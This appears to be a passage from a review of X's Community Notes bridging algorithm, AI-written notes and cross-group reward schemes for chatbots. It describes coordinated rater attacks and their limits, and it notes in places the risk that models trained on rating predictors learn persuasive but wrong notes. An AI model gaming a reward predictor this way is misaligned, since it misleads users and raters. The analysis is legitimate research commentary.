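In X's model, ρ_u is 1 for everyone. The software estimates it by removing the parts of a person's ratings explained by leniency and viewpoint. ρ_u is high if what remains rises and falls with the notes' scores. If what remains is unrelated to the scores, ρ_u moves towards zero and the person has less influence on every note. A penalty pulls ρ_u back towards 1 when there is little evidence. The resulting differences in influence are fairly small. On X's data from the six months before the 2024 US election, the lowest 1% of raters had less than 0.48 times the standard influence, and the highest 1% had more than 1.45 times.

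Goyal and colleagues also found that weighting raters by how predictable they are, the remedy that Alimohammadi and colleagues proposed, gives sharply more influence to raters with extreme positions. That could make partisan attacks more effective.

To test their own version offline, the researchers replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 of the 172,780 most active raters. A third of the altered raters voted by ideology, a third voted at random and a third always voted "helpful". Their average ρ_u fell to between about 0.48 and 0.62, while the honest raters' average stayed at 1 or slightly above. A randomly chosen altered rater had a lower ρ_u than a randomly chosen honest rater about 96% of the time.

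This worked even though more than half of the active raters were bad, whereas Truong and colleagues reported total failure at 12%. The two teams made very different assumptions about what bad raters do. Random votes largely cancel out, and the model attributes constant approval to leniency and ideological votes to viewpoint. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, all the bad raters voted against the same good notes, which shifts the consensus even if they never communicate. Estimates of how many bad raters the system can tolerate therefore mean little without a description of their behaviour.

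Goyal and colleagues also tested coordinated suppression, which is closer to that second case. They formed 100 groups of established raters, with each group drawn from one side, and made every member reject the same highly scored notes from the other side. They then measured the average squared change in those notes' standardised scores.

| Raters per group | Change under X's model | Change with ρ_u | Reduction |
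|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

The protection is modest. The best result was a 39% reduction in squared changes, which means that a typical score moved about 22% less. The test didn't measure how many notes would have kept Helpful status. Its attackers all came from one side, so it also didn't cover accounts that pretend to disagree with each other.

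A reputation score also gives people something new to manipulate. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a group could rate honestly for a while to gain influence and then use it on a few targets. A large enough group could shift the note scores that the system uses to judge everyone's reputation. Starting new raters at zero and making them earn influence would resist manipulation better, but it would slow down new notes and give newcomers no say at first.

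Goyal and colleagues defend giving some raters more weight against the objection that everyone's vote should count equally. They argue that rating notes is a way of pooling information, where it is normal to trust reliable sources more, and not an election. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but both their method and X's filter on raters' records judge reliability by agreement with what other raters conclude.

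### The price of open data

A coordinated group can use the code and data that X publishes for auditing to work out the positions the model assigns to the group's accounts. The public data is delayed by 48 hours, so nobody can use it to follow the ratings of a new note in real time. But the delay makes little difference to working out a rater's position, because the model calculates it from a long history of ratings.

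X could publish less, but Selvam and colleagues see no way to make the analysis much harder for attackers without giving up some transparency. A longer delay before publication would also keep outsiders from checking the system during an election, when they would most want to.

Keeping the code and data secret would mainly make the weakness harder to study. It wouldn't remove it, because any system that infers positions from freely chosen ratings has the same weakness. Truong and colleagues worked with X's code because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers its data or algorithm. Meta's first version used X's code, so a group trying to manipulate it could learn a good deal about it from X's files, while outside researchers can't check how well Meta's own safeguards work. A study of open data revealed the flaw in X's core model, and X changed its live system before the study was published.

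### Evidence of real campaigns

All the attacks described so far used simulated data or copies of X's records, and none of the three papers identifies a real campaign. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 Wired investigation, which includes reports of politically motivated down-rating, as evidence that people do try to influence the results. But a political motive doesn't prove coordination, since sincere partisans also vote against notes that hurt their side.

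Goyal and colleagues describe voting in partisan blocs, random voting, and constant approval or rejection as the most common attacks in practice, but cite no data on their frequency. Selvam and colleagues mention that X's safeguards address "contributor rating brigades" but don't report how many X has found.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes on one side. This could reveal a large campaign, but only if the observer knows which side each note is on. In their simulations, bad raters made the model's own estimates of that less accurate. A drop could also have an innocent cause, such as a change in the news. X is better placed to investigate because it can see account details missing from the public files. It could report how many notes each safeguard has held back and how many accounts it has removed for coordinated rating, which would give outsiders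 a first idea of how common real attempts are.

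## Trials of notes written by language models

Language models can word a note to suit both sides. Researchers tested such drafts in a 2024 survey, and X has let automated accounts propose notes alongside people since September 2025. Models can also predict how people would rate a draft, and one think tank has suggested letting models rate notes themselves.

### Supernotes

People often write several notes on the same post, each with part of the relevant information, and none of them succeeds. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to merge such notes into one. In the paper's example, a post announces that President Biden will cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note says he has no authority to do it, and another links to a plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Supernote includes both points and both links.

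The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidates for the post. It sees different selections of the existing notes in different orders, along with their ratings and tags.
2. A second model predicts how a particular rater would judge a particular candidate. This neural network, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, takes in numerical summaries of the post and the candidate, plus the rater's leniency and rater factor from X's algorithm. It gives a probability for each of the three possible ratings.
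3. The software draws a random jury from X's real raters and simulates a rating from each juror. It then fits X's equation to these ratings, keeping the jurors' positions fixed, to get a note intercept for every candidate.
4. It discards candidates that are argumentative, speculative or too long, or that contain new links. The remaining candidate with the highest intercept becomes the Supernote.

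The software draws each simulated rating in step 3 at random, so it records "helpful" about 60% of the time for a juror with a 60% chance of saying "helpful". Always recording the most likely rating would count every such juror as a supporter and inflate the scores. Drawing at random cut the average error in the predicted scores from 0.16 to 0.09. That error is still large for a system with a sharp threshold, since note B in the earlier example cleared 0.40 by only 0.06.

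De and colleagues also checked whether the simulated jury could pick the note that real raters had scored highest. It succeeded 76% of the time for posts with two notes and 49% of the time for posts with more than three.

In the human test, 42 US adults, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, each compared the Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts from a pool of 100, without knowing which note was which.

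| | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as the more helpful | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Average rating (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Average note intercept | 0.32 | 0.24 |

People clearly preferred the Supernotes, but the average one would not have been published, even though the researchers had used only posts for which the simulated jury scored the Supernote above 0.40. Each note had only about five human ratings, so the penalties in X's model may have pulled the scores down. Paid participants may also judge differently from volunteers. Selection probably contributed too, because the highest of 100 imperfect predictions is likely to be an overestimate.

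The "best existing notes" were also a fairly weak comparison, because the researchers selected them one hour after the third note on a post appeared and excluded posts where a note had already reached Helpful status.

In a follow-up test, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen notes from the same 100 candidates. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, so the jury's choice helped, though much of the advantage over human writers may come from merging the notes. The participants judged sources, clarity, context and tone. Nobody independently checked whether the Supernotes were accurate.

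### Models write and people decide

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting language models write notes while people do all the rating. Notes by people and models would enter one pool, and the bridging algorithm would decide which to show. The nine authors, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argue that trust in notes comes from who evaluates them, so letting models draft notes need not reduce it.

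They also proposed using the ratings to train the models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a high reward. When companies train chatbots this way, the reward usually reflects which of two answers a small group of hired labellers preferred. Here it would reflect how well a note is predicted to appeal to people on both sides of the divide.

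The model would draft a note, and a separate reward model would predict the rating p_u that each of many different users u would give it. The software would then look for the note intercept i_n and note factor f_n that minimise

Σ_u (p_u − μ − i_u − i_n − f_u·f_n)²

and use i_n as the main reward. This is X's scoring equation with predicted ratings in place of real ones. The choice of reward matters. A reward based on average approval would teach the model to write more like note A, the insult in the earlier example, while one based on the intercept would favour note B, the correction.

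Li and colleagues name four risks:

- A model trained to maximise its helpfulness score may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, with what looks like solid evidence behind them.
- People may stop writing notes, and perhaps stop rating them, if machines do most of the writing.
- Notes may converge on one bland style that offends nobody.
- Machines may write more notes than volunteers can rate.

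The paper's proposed remedies are mostly research ideas. Training could also reward unusual styles to discourage bland notes. Two models could debate a note's merits in front of the rater, which might expose false evidence. Software could group near-identical notes and show raters only a few different ones. The paper reports no trial of any of these remedies or of the training method.

### How X admits AI writers

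X promised that bots would have to earn the ability to write notes and that people would still rate the notes, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed rules. All six authors work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

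A new AI writer first submits 50 test notes. At least 95% of these must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. Another model, ClaimOpinion, then predicts whether raters would find that the notes address the post's claims without giving opinions. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

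The number of notes an admitted writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate, the share of its recent notes rated Helpful minus the share rated not helpful. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict don't count. If 14 of a writer's 100 counted notes are Helpful and 4 are not helpful, its hit rate is 10% and it can submit 50 notes a day. With 24 Helpful and 4 not helpful, the rate is 20% and the limit is 500. Notes by people would have a hit rate of only 1.4%, with 10.4% rated Helpful and 9.0% not helpful.

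These rules protect raters' time, but they give AI writers a reason to avoid subjects on which notes rarely succeed, such as elections and immigration.

### Seven months of AI notes

In an early count reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the Community Notes that became visible each day. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that the busiest account, an AI bot, published 1,143 notes between 1 September and mid-November.

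The R Street Institute, a US think tank, compared all AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The number of AI notes rose from 93 in September to 8,109 in February, while people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 each month.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Helpful status, politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
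| Helpful status, war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Helpful status, celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

AI notes did better than human notes on every topic. The ratio of AI to human performance was especially large for politics, where human notes often fail. Both kinds took about six hours to get a verdict, with no significant difference between them.

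Part of the gap arises because AI writers can submit only notes that call a post misleading, whereas 17.6% of the human notes in the table say the post needs no correction. Without those notes, the human rate could be as high as 10.8%.

R Street also reports that 88.8% of AI notes with a verdict were Helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. It applies each AI writer's rate to 7,040 notes that few people had rated and projects that 6,193 of them would be Helpful if enough people rated them. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that these notes would do as well as those that got a verdict, which are likely to be on posts that people care about.

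Raters who marked AI notes "not helpful" most often ticked "note not needed", which appeared on 50.6% of those ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

The R Street comparison can't separate how well AI accounts write notes from how well they choose posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, came closer to measuring the writing alone by comparing 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. The AI writer ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using Grok, X's language model, to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to draft notes.

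| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average note intercept, all ratings | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average note intercept, shared raters only | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Human notes on these posts reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time. R Street found the same rate for AI notes, but only 8.9% for human notes in general. Much of the AI accounts' success may therefore come from writing on posts where any competent note has a good chance. Li and Bakker studied only one writer's posts, so their result can't show how much of the success this explains.

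The lower Helpful rate for AI notes doesn't mean they were worse, because they tended to appear later than human notes. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and X's penalties hold down the scores of notes with few ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly but significantly higher than the human notes. Still, when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on a post, 71.0% of comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI note and 13.2% favoured the human one.

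In a statistical model of the individual ratings, AI notes had an advantage over human notes of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. A more detailed version of the model implies that the advantage disappears at a rater factor of about +0.55 and that raters further to the right preferred human notes. The paper's description of AI notes as doing better across the political spectrum therefore seems too generous. Their gain came mostly from the left and centre, without a matching loss on the moderate right.

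Raters could also see which notes were AI-generated, because X labels them. Some may have rated these notes higher or lower for that reason, which could not happen in the blind Supernotes test.

### X's own writer

By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of X's notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Indicator objects that the languages and topics the notes cover now depend on how a handful of hobbyists and researchers set up their software.

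X runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that between 2 and 29 June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It is subject to the same admission tests and quotas as outside writers.

One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note. Two versions of Grok then write up to three drafts each. X gave one version extra training on Community Notes data, an approach similar to Li and colleagues' proposal. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and other filters reject drafts that look unnecessary or poorly sourced. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, so raters spend less time on them.

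AI writers are no longer always late. Among all writers, the Community Writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of posts. X now lets successful AI writers see posts after a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether a claim is true.

Daily output of Helpful notes on X rose by 86% between early September 2025 and late September 2026, and 42% of posts with Helpful notes have only AI-written ones. X describes AI writing as an addition to human work, but some of those posts would have received a human note if an AI hadn't written one first. If the Community Writer still wrote at least 52% of Helpful notes in September, as it did in June, other writers supplied at most 48% of the new total, which equals 89% of the old total. Helpful notes by people have therefore probably fallen by a tenth or more. AI writers may not have caused this decline, since Indicator found that the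 number of people writing notes each month, between 30,000 and 40,000 in 2024, was already mostly declining in 2025.

The 22% figure suggests that the filters help limit the risk of overloading raters. However, 54% of notes in "Needs More Ratings" have fewer than the ten ratings that Miller and colleagues treat as the practical minimum for Helpful status.

There is much less evidence on persuasive but inaccurate notes. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable sources than people did. However, they could rate only 58% of its links, and a note can misreport a reliable source. None of the three evaluations had specialists check a sample of published AI notes for accuracy.

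### Drafts that people revise

In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes. An experienced note writer flags a post, the language model Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok can then publish a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions produced by 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

Human feedback tended to raise the notes' scores, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Grok was most likely to use suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely used opinions about whether the post deserved a note. Even so, Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone.

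The researchers identify a shortage of ratings as a main obstacle. The versions received 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or about 11 each, barely above the practical minimum of ten. X also treats each revision as a new note, so support for one correction may be divided among several versions. But most of these notes were on posts that had attracted no other kind of note, and such posts may interest fewer raters.

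### Predicting ratings and replacing raters

Human ratings determine whether a model's notes succeed, but a model that predicts those ratings has a less visible influence. X uses ClaimOpinion to help decide which AI writers to admit and which drafts its own writer submits. Raters can still reject a draft that ClaimOpinion overrates, but they never see a good draft that it underrates, so nobody discovers the mistake. Because it learned from past ratings, it may also favour notes that resemble earlier successes, which could lead to the blandness that Li and colleagues fear.

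Some researchers also test new systems with models in place of human raters. In *GitSearch* (2026), a model scores each AI note by comparing it with a human-written note that people found helpful. In *Better with Experience* (2026), which concerns notes on health, GPT-4.1 judges which of two notes is better, and human auditors say whether they agree with its decision and reasons. Reading the reasons first may make auditors more likely to agree. Such tests cost little to run and can reveal a missing fact, but they don't measure whether people who usually disagree would accept the same note.

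R Street proposes going further by letting models rate notes on the live system. It argues that raters' time is the main bottleneck, and that several models trained on ratings from across the political spectrum could represent different viewpoints. The models' ratings would be labeled, weighted less than human ones and checked regularly.

A predicted rating contains no new information about whether anyone accepts the note. Suppose 70% of left-leaning raters and 50% of right-leaning raters would approve of a note, but the model predicts 70% for both. Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, real ratings would give the note an intercept of 0.37 and it would stay hidden, while simulated ratings would give it 0.46 and X would publish it. Adding more simulated raters would not help, because they would all repeat the same error. Using several models would help only if they made different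 mistakes, which is unlikely if they all learned from the same ratings.

Giving simulated ratings less weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. In this example, the note would pass once simulated ratings made up about a third of the total weight.

A predictor also misses whatever its inputs leave out. The one in De and colleagues' Supernotes system represents each juror only by leniency and position on X's main line of disagreement, so it would make the same prediction for two jurors with the same numbers even if only one of them trusted health agencies. A model trained to write notes that a predictor scores highly will also tend to find the drafts that the predictor overrates. Those drafts waste some volunteers' time when humans rate them, but if simulated raters replaced the volunteers, the drafts would appear under posts as notes that both sides had approved.

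X could still use predictions to ease the bottleneck by choosing which notes to show people first, as long as only real ratings count towards publication. It would also keep collecting the ratings it needs to correct its predictors when the news or people's opinions change.

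## Proposals to choose and train AI answers by cross-group agreement

Chatbot companies also train their models on human ratings, but they usually pool the ratings instead of looking for agreement between groups. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers raters prefer. If two groups of raters consistently disagree, the chatbot learns the larger group's preferences.

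Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, and a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Answer 1 argues for the larger group's position. Answer 2 gives the best arguments on each side. Answer 3 says only that the question is complicated and that cities differ.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger group | 95% | 75% | 72% |
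| Approval in the smaller group | 10% | 70% | 72% |
| Pooled approval | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Product of the two rates | 0.095 | 0.525 | 0.518 |
| Minimum of the two rates | 10% | 70% | 72% |

Pooling picks Answer 1, which hardly anyone in the smaller group approves of. The product rule narrowly picks Answer 2, and the minimum rule picks Answer 3, the bland one.

A pooled reward model can't detect the division. It usually gives each answer a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer Answer 1 to Answer 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If everyone in the larger group prefers Answer 1 and everyone in the smaller group prefers Answer 2, then 80% of comparisons favour Answer 1, and the best fit is r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The model would learn the same difference if there were no groups and every rater chose Answer 1 four times out of five.

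Pooling satisfies most raters, which is a reasonable aim. But companies hire their raters, so the majority group among raters could be a minority among the chatbot's users.

### Agreeing on principles

A developer can apply bridging before any answers exist, by letting the public choose the principles a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a project by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles, called a constitution, that guides the choice between possible answers.

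A sample of 1,002 US adults proposed principles on Polis and voted on them. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive proposals, leaving 275. Polis divided the participants into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then ranked the proposals by group-informed consensus, so this stage used bridging. They took proposals from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The last proposal included scored 0.723, which requires about 85% approval in each group if both groups approve at the same rate.

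Participants agreed about most proposals anyway, with a median score of 0.70. The researchers also didn't train a model on principles chosen by a plain vote, so the experiment can't show what the bridging rule contributed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection overlooks that agreement is counted separately in each group, but it is partly right. If 14% of each group opposed a principle and everyone else agreed with it, the principle would score 0.74 and pass.

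Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points, borrowed from chess, summarise how often raters preferred one model to another. The paper's abstract describes the models as equivalent on these measures, but the harmlessness gap was barely statistically significant. The gap was small, as a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The model with the public constitution also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions, including disability, of a standard test.

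None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) still described it as an open question how far such models follow specific principles. Agreement on a principle also doesn't guarantee agreement on the answers it produces. For example, both groups can support the public constitution's principle that answers should be as unbiased and objective as possible, but disagree about which answer is unbiased.

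### Agreeing on policies and goals

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three projects to gather more detailed public guidance on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts, respectively. In each project, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, then wrote and voted on responses. Software estimated the missing votes and ranked the responses by the minimum rule, applied to groups defined by demographics such as age, religion and party.

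GPT-4 turned the top responses into policy clauses, which experts revised. A second public group then suggested changes, and about 1,000 people voted on the result. Each project took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

Overall support for the three policies ranged from 75% to 81%, and no demographic group gave any of them less than 70%. Even the vaccine policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. These votes are evidence that people with different politics can support the same guidelines, but not that the minimum rule was responsible, because experts and organisers edited the text after the ranking and no policy was chosen by plain vote for comparison. The project didn't train a model on the policies.

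A follow-up paper, *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), asked the public only about goals. Two people may both want a chatbot to improve someone's chances of surviving a health crisis but disagree about which reply would do that. The researchers wanted the public to decide the goal and experts to work out how to achieve it. Konya works for Remesh, whose platform both projects used, and Ovadya is a leading advocate of bridging, so independent replication would be useful.

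About 600 members of the public and seven mental health experts took part. A goal needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The final sets of goals had 96–98% support overall and at least 92% in every group. Support may have been this high partly because few people oppose helping someone in a mental health crisis.

The experts then wrote rules for achieving the goals and judged how much each rule would help, which gave the rule its weight. A language model grades an answer on every rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The answer's score is the weighted average:

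score = Σ (grade × weight) / Σ weight

An answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On 65 test answers, these scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements. Konya and colleagues propose using the score to train models, but did not train one.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, also searches for common ground but combines preferences differently. It helps a small group write a joint statement on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

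1. Each member writes an opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. Members rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the system produces revised statements for another vote.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants in its main experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that this preference was modest, at a little over 56%. Groups also became less divided. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the size of the minority, and its revised statements gave them more.

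These results don't directly support bridging, because the machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. In the car-ban example, if more than 62.5% of the larger group ranked Answer 1 first, they would make up over half of all voters, so Answer 1 would win however much the smaller group disliked it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also distinguishes the machine from systems that rely on bridging.

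Tessler and colleagues mention that a 2022 predecessor tried several rules, including one that counted only the most dissatisfied member, which is the minimum rule applied to individuals. They see a drawback in such rules, which compare how strongly different people feel, because a member could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid this particular problem.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that minorities had influence in the experiments only on average, so a majority could still override a minority in any particular discussion. They propose giving every group veto power in proportion to its size. Suppose a language model is equally likely to draft any of 100 statements. A group with 20% of the members can veto a statement if all of them prefer more than 80 of the others to it. For a group with 40% of the members, the threshold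 drops to more than 60.

Nobody has to define the groups in advance, because the guarantee covers every possible group. However, what a group can veto depends on what the model tends to write. If 1% of drafts insulted a minority, any group with more than 1% of the members could veto them. If half the drafts were insults, a group with 20% of the members could veto only the worst of them. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, and found that the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have vetoed. No real group has tried the veto-based alternative.

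### Scoring answers by approval from each side

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed applying bridging to AI answers, so that a chatbot's default answer to a controversial question has "maximum equal approval". This means that the same share of each side approves of the answer, and that share is as high as possible. Stray compared this with Wikipedia's policy that the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. People only have to find that the answer represents their side fairly among others, even if they would prefer a different answer.

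Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the proposal precise. They first discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides. In the car-ban example, all three answers survive the first step and Answer 3 wins, as it does under the minimum rule.

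The two rules can differ when there are few answers to choose from. Suppose there are only two answers, one with 90% approval in the first group and 60% in the second, and the other with 50% and 61%. The minimum rule picks the first answer. The smallest-gap rule picks the second, which lowers approval by 40 points in one group and raises it by one point in the other. Stray and colleagues report that different versions of their rule gave similar results on their data, but a system that relied on the gap alone could make poor choices.

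For the test, 7,434 people in the United States rated answers on 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. The researchers adapted 200 questions, some neutral and some politically charged, from Reddit posts. Five AI models gave their usual answers to each question. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, which had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants stated their position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing how the researchers had produced it.

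The balanced answers most often came closest to maximum equal approval, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Their approval was less than 10% below that of answers that took the participant's own side. On average, liberals liked the usual answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, while Grok's lean varied by issue. An earlier study, which Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, also found that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers and that more users trusted neutral ones.

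The study is good experimental evidence that people who disagree about an issue can approve of the same answer. The evidence is stronger for types of answer than for individual answers, because each of the 1,600 answers received an average of about 19 of the 29,736 ratings. The researchers got the balanced answers by instructing a model, without training one on approval. Participants rated single answers in a survey, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep using a chatbot that always answered this way.

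### Reward models for several groups

Stray suggests that software could learn to predict each side's approval of an answer and use the prediction as a training reward. X's extra training of Grok on Community Notes data is related, but it is for writing notes, not answering users' questions.

A separate line of research trains models to serve several groups of raters fairly. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) discusses one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to improve the result for whichever group is worst off. In its usual form, the method learns a reward r_g for each group g and trains the model to maximise

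min over g of (average of r_g over all questions)

MaxMin-RLHF resembles the minimum rule, but it takes the minimum of the groups' average approval, so it doesn't ensure that any single answer bridges a divide. Suppose model X answers two questions. In group A, 95% approve of the first answer and 10% of the second, and in group B the figures are reversed. Each of model Y's two answers has 50% approval in both groups. Each group's average is 52.5% for X and 50% for Y, so MaxMin-RLHF scores X higher, even though each of X's answers has only 10% approval in one of the groups. A bridging reward would take the lower of the two groups' approval rates for each answer and then average across answers, which gives X 10% and Y 50%.

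*SharedRep-RLHF* shows that a minority group's results under MaxMin-RLHF get worse as its share of the data shrinks. In a sample of 1,000 ratings, a group that supplies 20% provides 200, enough to estimate an approval rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. A group that supplies 2% provides only 20, and the margin grows to about 22 points. The paper proposes learning features that all groups' preferences share, so that a small group's reward model can draw on everyone's data.

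*APPA* (2026) criticises training on the worst-off group alone because each step ignores the other groups. Its method gives every group some weight, and the paper reports better results for both the average group and the worst-off one. The weights can decide which answer wins. If the smaller group in the car-ban example has weight w and the larger one has 1 − w, Answer 1 scores 95 − 85w, Answer 2 scores 75 − 5w and Answer 3 scores 72. Answer 1 wins if the smaller group has less than 25% of the weight, Answer 2 if it has between 25% and 60%, and Answer 3 if it has more than 60%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several ways of combining group rewards when each group evaluates answers with its own reward model.

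These papers tested training methods, whereas Stray's reward is still only a proposal. But the papers measured how well a model serves each group's preferences, not whether opponents accept the same answer. A direct test would train two copies of a chatbot on the same ratings, one with a pooled reward and one with a bridging reward for each answer. People from both sides would then rate the answers, and specialists would check them for accuracy. None of the studies described here did this.

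### Bland answers and missing common ground

The minimum rule picks Answer 3 because it gains two points in the smaller group, even though it tells the user almost nothing. Konya and colleagues published estimated votes on vaccine information that show a similar pattern. The proposal that the AI "should rely heavily on" sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization had 55% support overall and 49% in the least supportive group shown. The proposal that AI should stay away from the topic also had 55% overall, but 51% in its least supportive group. A two-point difference between estimates means little, but a ranking that used only the minimum would have put avoidance first. The finished policy did give substantive guidance, such as preferring medical journals to pharmaceutical companies where they conflict.

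Defenders can reply that people don't necessarily approve of empty answers. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may win little approval even if it has no political slant. Their balanced answers presented each side's arguments and did well. The model trained on the public constitution seemed to decline more often to give political opinions, but it answered some factual questions that the other model avoided.

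A developer could also use cross-group approval as a minimum standard instead of the final score. If every answer needed at least 70% approval in each group, Answers 2 and 3 would both qualify, and the developer could choose the more informative one. Someone would still have to decide how to measure informativeness.

On some questions, no answer will have much support from both sides. Community Notes can then leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to reply to the user, even if only to refuse. Stray suggests that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't directly handle cases where a decision is necessary but no consensus exists. They suggest switching to a simple approval count, which would again let the larger group decide.

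Others question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. A statement that everyone accepts may hide the disagreement the group needed to discuss. This objection is stronger when a machine writes a group's joint statement than when a chatbot explains both sides to one user.

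### Groups and rights

Applying a bridging rule to AI answers requires knowing which groups disagree, and those groups change with the question. Stray and colleagues therefore asked for each person's position on each issue instead of using party labels. This works for a survey of 20 issues, but a chatbot receives questions on countless subjects in many countries, and its developer can't run a survey for each one. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that the performance of one group-based training method depends heavily on dividing people accurately.

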